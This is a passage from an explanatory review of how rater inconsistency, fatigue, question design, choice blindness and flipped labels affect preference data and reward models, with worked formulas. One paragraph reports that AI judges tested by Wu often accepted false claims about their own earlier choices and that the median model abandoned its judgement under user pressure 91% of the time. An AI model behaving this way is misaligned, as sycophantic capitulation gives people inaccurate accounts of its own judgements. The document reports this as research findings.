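The models differed more clearly in their predictions than in their accuracy. For offensive language, agreement (alpha) between the one-screen model and the other four ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among those four. The layout had therefore affected the model's predictions, but models did not do better on test labels from their own layout, unlike the reward models trained and judged using GPT-3.5-Turbo.

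### Fatigue and the order of items

Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain some of these results. In the two layouts with separate rounds, raters judged up to 50 tweets for one label and then judged the same tweets for the other. The researchers suspected that boredom and tiredness made the second round of judgements worse, but had not tested this.

Some of the results fit the fatigue explanation. Models predicted offensive-language labels less well when those labels were collected in the second round rather than the first. When hate speech came second, a model trained on the labels needed more data to reach acceptable performance. But fatigue should also have made second-round hate-speech labels harder to predict, and there was no similar drop. Raters might also be less inclined to call a tweet hateful after calling it offensive, even if they weren't tired.

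Each tweet's position within a round could help separate these explanations. Fatigue should build gradually across both rounds, while the effect of having already answered another question should appear as soon as the second round begins. This test would need the tweets in random order.

The previous items can influence an answer too. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a rater who noticed this while scoring texts for a second time. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the rater tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might have received after more objective texts. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in other work, including a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues that found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language. Such effects could lower test-retest agreement even if the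 rater's view of each text never changed, because a text would usually come after different texts the second time.

Showing items to each rater in a different random order stops the effect from always helping or hurting the same items, but leaves it in the data as noise. Direct comparisons may avoid some of this noise. If an unusually bad answer makes the next two seem better by the same amount, a rater comparing those two will still prefer the same one. If the rater scores them separately at different points in the session, only one may benefit, and their ranking may change. This may explain some of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons, although neither study of the two formats tested it.

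Adding a step to the task can also shift the answers. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), an experiment on the role of lived experience in labelling, 60 raters completed an added elicitation step and 44 did not. Average harm ratings were 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. Raters who completed the step did not spend longer on each item, so extra time is unlikely to explain the increase. Their labels for the same item also varied more, perhaps partly because each item had about 20 raters with the step and 15 without it. The step may have helped raters notice harms they would otherwise have missed, or it may have pushed them towards seeing harm, and the averages are consistent with either.

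### More guidance and better tools

Developers can also change the information and tools raters have when they decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building reward models for Skywork AI. Raters checked pairs of AI responses under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second, they also saw guidance written by a language model, which described the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a good response should contain, and how to judge that particular pair. In the third, they followed a full protocol that let them use search engines and other AI models. The protocol required them to check factual claims by searching and to test code by running it, but left the final decision to them.

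The baseline was a reward model trained on a filtered starting dataset, which scored 71.0 on average across several benchmarks. The researchers added the labels from each condition separately:

| Training data | Average score | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
| With bare labelling | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With added guidance | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full protocol and tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

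All the gains are measured against the same baseline, so the full protocol gained 2.1 points more than guidance and 2.8 points more than bare labelling. These differences are better evidence about labelling than the gains over the baseline, which could partly come from having more data.

The same raters worked in all three conditions but labelled a different set of pairs in each, so they could not repeat answers from memory. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare labelling is therefore too small to interpret, and the 0.7-point advantage of guidance over bare labelling is weak evidence that guidance helps. Differences between the sets are less likely to explain the improvement from the full protocol, but practice could have contributed if the raters did the conditions in that order.

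A higher benchmark score does not show that the raters became more consistent. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the sources of error in a label:

label = true label + item difficulty + the rater's stable tendencies + situational noise

Situational noise, which includes fatigue and distraction, makes the same rater answer differently on two occasions. The rater can make the other errors both times. In one of Chew and colleagues' illustrations, a rater without medical expertise twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D.

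An invented example shows how accuracy and stability can move separately. Suppose that raters choose between two responses, one of which is correct. If their usual answer is correct on a share c of the pairs and their flip rate is e, then

accuracy = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

| Raters | Usual answer correct | Flip rate | Accuracy | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no help | 80% | 15% | 71% | 74.5% |
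| Steadier but no better informed | 80% | 5% | 77% | 90.5% |
| Better informed but no steadier | 90% | 15% | 78% | 74.5% |
| Steadier but misled by the guidance | 70% | 5% | 68% | 90.5% |

The second and third groups would supply almost equally accurate labels, so a benchmark could not distinguish them. The fourth group would do very well in a retest but produce worse labels than raters with no help. This is a particular risk when a language model writes the guidance, because its mistakes can push every rater in the same direction and also raise inter-rater agreement.

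The tools in the full protocol probably improved accuracy at least partly by giving raters information they lacked. A search can establish a date, and running a program can reveal a bug that a careful reader would miss, but neither can determine which of two poems is better. Several benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' main evaluation test factual or logical correctness, so the gain may be smaller on questions of taste or values.

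Liu and colleagues could also have measured stability by adding hidden repeats to each condition, with the responses swapped. Raters would need to write a new judgement each time without seeing their earlier notes. Comparing the repeated answers with known correct ones, where these exist, would show whether the help made raters steadier, better informed or both.

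## Adaptive questioning and second looks: does asking differently give steadier answers?

Developers can change which questions raters see as well as how those questions look. A system that chooses each question based on earlier answers may learn a rater's preferences before the rater tires. Developers can also let raters revisit their judgements or decline to choose.

### How a system picks the next question

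Researchers call this adaptive approach active learning. Suppose a developer wants to know how many extra years of life a rater counts as equal to one child dependent, and the answer lies between 0 and 16. Each question offers a kidney to either a patient with one more child or a patient who would gain more years. For a rater whose true figure is 9.5 years, the questions could go like this:

| Extra years for the other patient | Rater's choice | Range that remains |
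|---|---|---|
| 8 | The parent | 8 to 16 |
| 12 | The patient who gains more years | 8 to 12 |
| 10 | The patient who gains more years | 8 to 10 |
| 9 | The parent | 9 to 10 |

Four answers narrow the range to one year. If the number of years in each question were random, this would take about 30 answers on average.

Real systems handle many facts at once, so they fit a model to all the answers so far and use it to score possible questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two ways of doing this. One picks the comparison whose two options have the closest scores, as the paper's extended version explains. The other is Bayesian, which means that it keeps track of how uncertain the model is. It picks the comparison with the highest

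expected information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the rater's preferences

### Close calls and early mistakes

Active learning tends to move towards questions that are close calls for the rater. In the example, the last two questions were within half a year of the rater's true figure, compared with only about one in 16 random questions. The kidney-allocation studies found that people's answers are least stable on pairs like these.

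An early mistake also affects the later questions. If the rater picks the wrong patient in the first question, the range becomes 0 to 8 years. The system then asks about 4, 6 and 7 years, and the rater answers correctly each time. The estimate ends up between 7 and 8, about two years too low, and no later question could correct it.

The mistake does limited damage because the choice was fairly close. A rater whose true figure was 15 would be less likely to make the same mistake, but if they did, their estimate would also be the same, more than seven years too low. A change of mind can do more harm, because if the rater's figure moves from 9.5 to 15 after the second question, the system has already ruled out 15.

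Active learning does not have to favour close calls. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learn from people's choices between two movements. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, halving the possibilities might mean asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The researchers proved that one popular selection rule gives its highest score to a question with two identical options.

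They recommend choosing questions by expected information instead. Suppose that two sets of priorities are equally likely and predict opposite answers. The information from one answer, measured in bits, depends on how reliably the rater's answer follows his or her priorities:

| Chance that the answer follows the rater's priorities | Expected information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
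| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

An answer that is 90% reliable is worth about 18 answers that are 60% reliable. The best question is one that the rater finds easy but whose answer the system cannot predict.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people on a real robot. Participants answered 15 questions chosen by expected information and 15 by the popular rule, in random order, and found the first kind easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. The study did not repeat questions, so it does not show that easier questions got steadier answers. The method also relies on a model of how people choose, and if that model is wrong, its estimates of which questions are easy may be wrong too.

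### When adaptive questions do no better than random ones

Keswani and colleagues argue that active learning depends on three assumptions: people's preferences stay the same, the system uses the right kind of model, and answers contain little noise. They tested these assumptions with simulated people, who each assigned weights to 3 to 15 facts and answered up to 50 comparisons. They then measured how well the model learned from each person's answers predicted that person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

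When all three assumptions held, both active methods beat random questions. The results were mixed when one of them failed:

| What went wrong | Where active learning still helped | Where it did no better than random questions, or did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed once | Five facts and an early change (Bayesian method) | Ten facts and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons |
| The model had the wrong form | Small mismatches | Large mismatches |
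| Noise affected each choice | Even with heavy noise (Bayesian method) | Heavy noise (closest-scores method) |
| Noise affected the weights themselves | Only with little noise | Most noise levels |

In the simulations of changing preferences, some people switched from using every fact to using only the most important one. Others switched from one fact to all of them, or adopted completely new weights. Old answers mislead any system after such a change, but active learning also uses them to choose the next questions. Active learning recovered worst when people adopted new weights.

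These changes were sudden and mostly drastic. The extended paper describes milder simulations, in which simulated people went from using all the facts to using their top four, or the reverse. Both active methods recovered well and beat random questions. These milder simulations may be closer to what real raters do, since the stable raters in the five-session kidney study also came to rely on fewer facts, though gradually.

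To test what happens when the system uses the wrong kind of model, the researchers simulated people who followed if-then rules, weighed one fact differently depending on another, or used facts that the system did not have. For example, someone might care more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young. A model that adds up weighted facts cannot represent this, however well the system chooses its questions.

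When noise affected each choice, answers were least reliable on close pairs. As this noise grew, the closest-scores method lost its advantage, but the Bayesian method kept it. Close pairs are therefore a problem mainly for methods that don't account for this unreliability.

Noise in the weights seems to do more harm than noise added to the choice, but the comparison is uneven. The simulations used σ for the size of both kinds of noise. A calculation from the published set-up shows that a given σ in the weights disturbs the difference between two options about four times as much as the same σ added to the choice. This may account for some of the apparent difference in harm.

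Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring a person's first few answers or giving older answers less weight, but point out that most such fixes require knowing in advance what will go wrong. A developer could look for changes in a person's judgements by mixing random comparisons into the adaptive ones and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting the person's answers to the random ones.

The simulations did not include fatigue, which is one of the main reasons for asking fewer questions. Asking fewer questions may not reduce fatigue much in short sessions, since the conjoint experiments found little decline over 30 choices. No human study appears to have tested whether adaptive questioning makes raters' answers steadier.

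### Giving people a second look

Another approach is to let people reconsider. The conference paper *Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,313 participants, which followed a pilot with 148 and an exploratory study with 451. Participants used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They then judged the cases again in three groups. One group saw the cases on separate screens, and another saw both cases in a pair on one screen. The third also saw each pair together, but first reviewed their earlier judgements and said whether these were consistent.

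In the first round, participants gave different scores to the two cases in 62% of pairs. The inconsistency score adds up the gaps between the two judgements in all five pairs, so it runs from 0 to 25:

| | Separate screens | One screen | One screen after the consistency question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs that became more consistent | 56% | 68% | 66% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |
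| Inconsistent pairs that stayed the same | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Average inconsistency score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction per participant | 23% | 38% | 48% |

Participants reduced their inconsistency significantly more when they saw the cases together than when they saw them separately (p < 0.001). The further gain from the consistency question was not significant (p = 0.069).

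Most of the inconsistencies were probably small. The average gap in an inconsistent pair was about 1.7 points, and a one-point gap was enough to count as inconsistent. Some participants may also have seen a real moral difference between cases that the researchers treated as equivalent.

Random wavering could explain some of the improvement in pairs that started out inconsistent, because answers that happen to be far apart the first time will usually be closer the next time. But wavering alone would also push some consistent pairs apart, so it should not lower the average score across all five pairs. That score fell in every group, which suggests that people did become more consistent, provided they judged all the pairs again.

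Consistency between similar cases differs from test-retest agreement. Someone who gives two equivalent cases a 2 and a 5 must change at least one answer to make them match, which lowers agreement between the first and second rounds. To learn whether the new answers are steadier, researchers would need to ask a third time, preferably some days later and with the cases on separate screens.

### Pressure to look consistent

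Showing people that they have contradicted themselves may just push them to hide it. Soares (2016) calls this false consistency in *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, a post on his blog, Minding Our Way. In his example, Carol proposes five years in prison for a homeless person who steals $10,000. She first thinks of about ten years for a banker who steals $10 million, but says life because she feels she must match her earlier answer. A reward model trained on her revised answer would learn a punishment she might not support.

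Some results from the experiment count against this explanation. Even the group that saw the cases on separate screens became more consistent, although nobody pointed out their contradictions. The consistency question put the most pressure on participants, but it did not increase the share of inconsistent pairs they resolved. Participants also left some contradictions unresolved after openly recognising them.

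These results do not rule out social pressure. Repeating the questions could by itself suggest that the first answers were wrong, and showing two similar cases on one screen suggests that the answers should match. The consistency question may also have had an effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found that people notice inconsistencies in other people's judgements more often than in their own. Making participants more accountable for their judgements had no effect. However, the study measured whether people recognised inconsistency, not whether they changed their answers to look better.

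A stronger test would be to give the same participants new pairs of equivalent cases later. A participant should judge the new pairs more consistently if they had really changed their views, but not if they had only matched their answers on the screen.

Repetition can also change moral judgements without any pressure. In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted 607 people news headlines about corporate wrongdoing. After 15 days, participants rated these acts as less unethical than ones they had not seen before. If a second look similarly affects harm ratings, raters could become both more consistent and more lenient.

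### Letting raters say that they are undecided

Some answers may be unstable because the rater would rather not choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave two groups the same 15 kidney-allocation questions. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin:

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Coin flips |
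|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |
| Coin flip allowed (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people had to choose, the less popular patients received 16.6% of the votes. In the group that could flip a coin instead, these patients received 11.3% if the flips are left out, and 22.7% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of counting the flips (p < 0.01), although their test appears to treat each person's 15 votes as independent. To match the forced votes, the flips would have to split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patients. Many undecided people therefore seem to have leaned towards one patient but preferred not to choose.

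Forcing a choice can make a trivial difference look important. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. If 90% of forced choices favoured the patient who drank less, a Bradley-Terry model would learn a reward margin of 2.2. Even if those choices were very stable, the margin would not show that most people wanted to give both patients an equal chance.

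People may be undecided for several reasons. McElfresh and colleagues built models in which people avoid choosing because the options are too similar or very different, because both are good or both are bad, or because each is better in some way. No single model fitted most people best, so developers should not automatically treat "undecided" as a tie.

An "undecided" option can also make it easier for tired raters to avoid thinking. Repeating some questions would help show how raters use it. A rater who is torn over particular pairs should choose it for the same pairs each time, while one who is saving effort should choose it more often late in a session.

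AI models may still struggle to learn which cases leave people undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on answers from 132 people who could pick a patient or choose a coin flip. The models began to choose coin flips too, but more than 60% of these were in cases where the person had picked a patient. They also missed over 75% of the cases where the person had chosen a coin flip. The training pooled everyone's answers, so some of these errors may arise because people differ in when they prefer not to choose.

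## Swapped answers and corrupted labels: what raters notice and what reward models absorb

Retests measure whether raters give the same answer again. In the single-author preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone secretly replaces their answer with the opposite one. Wu also reversed labels in a preference dataset to see how many wrong labels a reward model can absorb.

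### Fifty raters and 200 swapped answers

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, and each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For ten of the pairs, raters then saw a new page with only one response, presented as their choice, and were asked to explain why they had picked it. In four of these ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. No label revealed the swap, and raters could not compare the two responses again.

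Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The 18 objections came from 11 people. A swap counted as detected only if the rater wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen, so criticising the response was not enough.

Language models also sorted the written reasons by which response they described, and Wu checked the results by hand:

| What the rater's reasons referred to | Share of swaps |
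|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the rater had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 21.0% |
| Neither response in particular | 35.5% |

Only the 21% are clear cases of raters defending a choice they had not made. One of these raters had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then displayed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate. More than a third of the reasons described the response that the rater had originally chosen. These raters may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or they may have noticed the swap and said nothing.

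### Faces, moral opinions and photographs

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option one chose has been swapped for another. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once.

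People notice swapped answers more often when the answers are their moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, for example by changing "forbidden" to "permitted", while the ratings stayed the same. When participants read these statements aloud, they corrected about a third of the reversed general principles and nearly half of the reversed statements on current issues. They were more likely to correct a reversal if they had rated the statement strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale.

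Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose the more beautiful of two photographs in 30 trials, eight of which included a swap. After explaining the trick, the researchers gave participants a sheet with all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. The results differ sharply from those of the earlier studies:

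| Study | What people judged | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed at once or reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral statements | 41% | 47% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Photographs | 56% | 92% |

Some participants may have identified swaps only in hindsight, by comparing the photograph they remembered explaining with the one they would normally prefer. But pupils widen with surprise, and theirs also widened more after swaps they did not report at the time than after ordinary trials. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it.

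Something similar may have happened in Wu's study, where nine of the 39 raters who never objected to a swap described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a reward model, because labelling platforms record only the choice, so a rater who notices a swap and stays silent leaves the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice. That would be true if platforms swapped people's answers, but in ordinary labelling they keep the original click unchanged.

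### A missed swap is not an unstable preference

Failing to notice a swap does not show that the original choice was unstable. A rater who would choose response A 95% of the time but immediately forgets each choice could miss every swap, yet their test-retest agreement would be 90.5%. A rater who chooses by tossing a coin and remembers the result perfectly would catch every swap, but their test-retest agreement would be 50%. The 91% therefore cannot be converted into a flip rate, and Wu lists test-retest stability as a question for future research.

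Hall and colleagues are also reluctant to treat a missed reversal as proof that someone has no real attitude. They point out that, by that standard, half the Swedish population would have no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day.

The choice of response pairs may also have contributed to Wu's result. The raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between, and someone who barely prefers one response has little reason to object when shown the other as their choice. The evidence on this is mixed. People corrected strong moral opinions more often than weak ones, but Johansson and colleagues found that swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones.

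Wu's study casts doubt on confirmation screens like the one in the kidney-allocation research. If raters can overlook a substituted response, they can also overlook a misclick, so a low correction rate is weak evidence that misclicks are rare.

Wu also tested whether AI judges would be harder to mislead. Fifteen language models each chose between responses in 200 pairs and were then calmly told that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. But the models could reread their earlier answers in the conversation. When those answers gave a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user instead said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These results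 show how models respond to a user's claims, not whether they would give the same judgement in a fresh conversation.

### How random flips shrink the reward margin

Wrong labels can still reach a reward model through misreading, fatigue or software errors. The simplest case is a flip rate e that is the same for every comparison. If raters would choose A with probability p without these flips, Clayton and colleagues' formula for survey answers gives the probability q that a recorded label favours A:

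q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If raters truly prefer answer A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded probability q that A wins is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these labels learns a score margin equal to the log-odds of q, ln(q / (1 − q)). The flips reduce this margin from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher.

The order survives because the formula can also be written as

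q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

As long as e is below one half, q stays on the same side of 50% as p. However, the flips shrink wide margins proportionally more than narrow ones:

| True preference for A | Margin with no flips | With 10% flips | With 20% flips | With 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
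| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

If 20% of labels are flipped, no reward margin can exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however clear the preference is. Without flips, a response that 99% of raters prefer has a margin 11 times as wide as one that 60% prefer, but the flips reduce this ratio to less than six.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer picks the highest-scoring response, only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning, their size matters too, because they are weighed against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every score halved, halving the penalty would restore the balance. But if some scores shrank more than others, no single change to the penalty would correct them all, and a serious fault that nearly everyone rejects would count for too little relative to minor matters of taste.

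Uniform flips also produce data that no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits exactly, so training can only approximate them. Suppose the true margin is 2.20 between A and B and 2.20 between B and C, which makes 4.39 between A and C. After 20% flips, the margins are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, but in a Bradley-Terry model the third must equal the sum of the other two.

### Reversing labels in a real dataset

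To measure these effects, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) as reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu then tested them on 8,552 other pairs whose labels were unchanged.

Reversing 16% of labels was enough to halve DeBERTa's average reward margin, while Gemma's took 33%. DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred response got the higher score, fell much more slowly:

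| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the choice differed from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The flip formula predicts the difference between margin and accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a margin can halve without changing it. The formula also roughly predicts the flip rate at which DeBERTa's margin halves. Under the formula, halving the margin takes 19% flips for a 90% preference and 8% for a 99% preference.

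But the formula does not explain Gemma's 33%, because flipping 25% of the labels is always enough to halve a margin that fits the labels exactly. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust to corruption. Alternatively, Gemma's margins may have been wider than the corrupted labels justified, which would make it overconfident rather than robust. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to five levels of corruption, with three training runs at each.

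Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which fits the result at 10% corruption better than the result at 30%. The model trained on uncorrupted labels was only about 17 points more accurate than chance, the level accuracy fell to at 50% corruption. The 4.5-point fall at 30% is about a quarter of that advantage.

The third column suggests that a small fall in accuracy can hide larger changes in the model's choices. With 10% of labels reversed, the model changed its choice on 11% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6% of pairs must therefore have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Corruption may not have caused all of these changes, since two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some close pairs.

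Corruption also raised the correlation between a response's length and its score, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed. Length may have kept its influence because it is easy to learn, while the reversed labels may have obscured less obvious signs of quality.

These percentages are on top of the errors HH-RLHF already contained. Wu puts the existing noise at 10–15%, citing a 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and the raters. That rate alone does not support such a low estimate. If independent flips by both groups caused all the disagreement, each group would have to flip about 25% of labels, though some of the disagreement probably reflects lasting differences of opinion. If 15% of labels are already wrong, reversing a random 16% leaves 26% wrong rather than 31%, because some reversals correct earlier errors.

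Wu's statistical tests could detect when even 10% of labels were corrupted, but they required training several models or having a clean reference model, which developers rarely have. Repeating some comparisons without telling raters could reveal who is inconsistent, and it requires neither.

### Reversing the close pairs

Real errors are unevenly spread, so Wu also reversed specific groups of labels. Reversing labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins nearly eliminated the average reward margin in both models, while reversing the 30% with the widest margins left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the narrow-margin reversal and 23% after the wide-margin one.

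Reversing every close pair is much harsher than ordinary instability. Raters who waver on close pairs would flip about half of them at most. If close pairs made up 30% of the dataset, flipping half of them would reverse about 15% of all labels and leave the labels on close pairs uninformative. Wu's reversed labels consistently favoured the wrong response, which would happen with real raters only if something pushed most of them in the same direction.

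The result is also surprising, because the Bradley-Terry model suggests that reversing clear pairs should do more damage than reversing close ones. Reversing a pair with a 55% preference changes the best-fitting margin from 0.20 to −0.20, while reversing one with a 95% preference changes it from 2.94 to −2.94.

Wu argues that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, which is true when the labels are correct. A correct label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.50 at a margin of 0 but only 0.05 at a margin of 3. But a reversed label at a margin of 3 pushes the scores the other way with a strength of 0.95, nearly twice that of any label at a margin of 0. Wu's argument therefore doesn't explain why reversing the clear pairs did so little damage. The result needs replication before developers use it to decide which errors matter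 most.

### Picking the best of 64 responses

To test whether reward models trained on corrupted labels select worse responses, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from sets of one to 64. Wu then scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels.

According to this judge, choosing with the clean model improved the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption, choosing the highest-scoring response was no better than choosing at random. But the 50% model's own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer looking only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

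Neither result at 50% is surprising. A model can't learn which answers people prefer from labels that are reversed half the time. Its own scores would still rise, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, whatever they measure. The shrinking gain at lower flip rates is more relevant to real labelling, where the studies of repeated choices imply rates nearer 10–20%.

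The clean reward model that served as the judge was trained on the same dataset, so it shared any faults in the original labels, such as a bias toward long responses. The results therefore measure how far each corrupted model departed from the clean one, and people might have judged the chosen responses differently.

### A loss that corrects for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, it is possible to change the training formula to compensate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed such a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same correction works for reward models:

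corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e)

The subtraction removes the average effect of the flips. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the model has a margin of 2 in favour of the response the rater really prefers. The ordinary loss is 0.13 for the correct label and 2.13 for the reversed one. The corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. The correct label appears 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, which is 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss without flips.

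In the earlier example, where the recorded preference was 74%, minimising the corrected loss would restore the true preference of 90% and the margin of 2.20. This in effect builds into training the correction that Clayton and colleagues apply to survey results.

A common alternative, label smoothing, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × loss for the recorded label + e × loss for the opposite label

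This keeps the model from becoming overconfident but narrows the margin further. In the example, the learned preference would fall from 74% to 64%, with a margin of 0.59.

The correction makes each label count for more, including the wrong ones, so the model needs more data to average out the errors. Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis implies that training needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The same arithmetic helps explain why accuracy fell so little in Wu's experiment. With 30% of labels reversed, 160,800 pairs are equivalent to roughly 26,000 clean ones, which is still a large dataset.

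The corrected loss also increases the risk of overfitting. The ordinary loss cannot fall below zero, but the corrected loss for a single comparison keeps falling as the margin in favour of the recorded label grows. A model that memorises individual comparisons could therefore widen its margins without limit, including on wrong labels.

### Tests with artificial flips and human labels

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method on a task with known answers. A language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. The researchers kept only pairs with clearly different scores, then reversed 40% of the training labels at random:

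| Training labels and loss | Average score with DPO | Average score with a reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The correction worked well here, but this test matched its assumptions exactly. The researchers knew the flip rate, and every label had the same chance of being wrong.

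They also trained models on HH-RLHF without adding errors, to test the method on the noise already in the human labels. Since the true flip rate was unknown, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on other labels from the dataset. For Llama-2-7B, the corrected loss improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary loss and 39.2% for the smoothed loss. The three losses ranked in the same order for GPT-2 Large, a smaller model.

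These gains may not come from correcting human errors. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the corrected loss pushes the scores harder than the ordinary loss on every comparison, while the smoothed loss pushes them less hard. The three methods performed better the harder they pushed. With a higher learning rate, the ordinary loss might have matched the corrected one. Language models judged the responses, so the test does not show whether people would have preferred them.

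For a more direct test, developers could ask raters to judge the same comparisons many times. They could then train one model with the correction and one without, using only the first answer to each comparison, and check which better predicted how often raters chose each response over all the repeats. This would show whether the correction recovers people's preferences from noisy labels, but it would not reveal errors that raters repeat.

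### Which flip rate to use

The correction depends on telling mistakes apart from close calls. If a rater chooses A 75% of the time because the two responses are nearly equal, the flip rate measured from repeats is 25%. Entering that rate in the formula gives a corrected preference of (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.5), or 100%. Training would then push the reward model's margin as wide as possible on a pair the rater found close.

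More repeats would not reveal the flip rate. If the recorded preference is 74%, the true preference could be 90% with a flip rate of 20%, or 74% with no flips. A thousand independent repeats would only confirm the 74%. To estimate the flip rate, developers need comparisons where the right answer is obvious, because almost every contrary answer there is a mistake. If the rate of about 1% from the easy kidney pairs applied to every pair, correcting for it would hardly change the margins.

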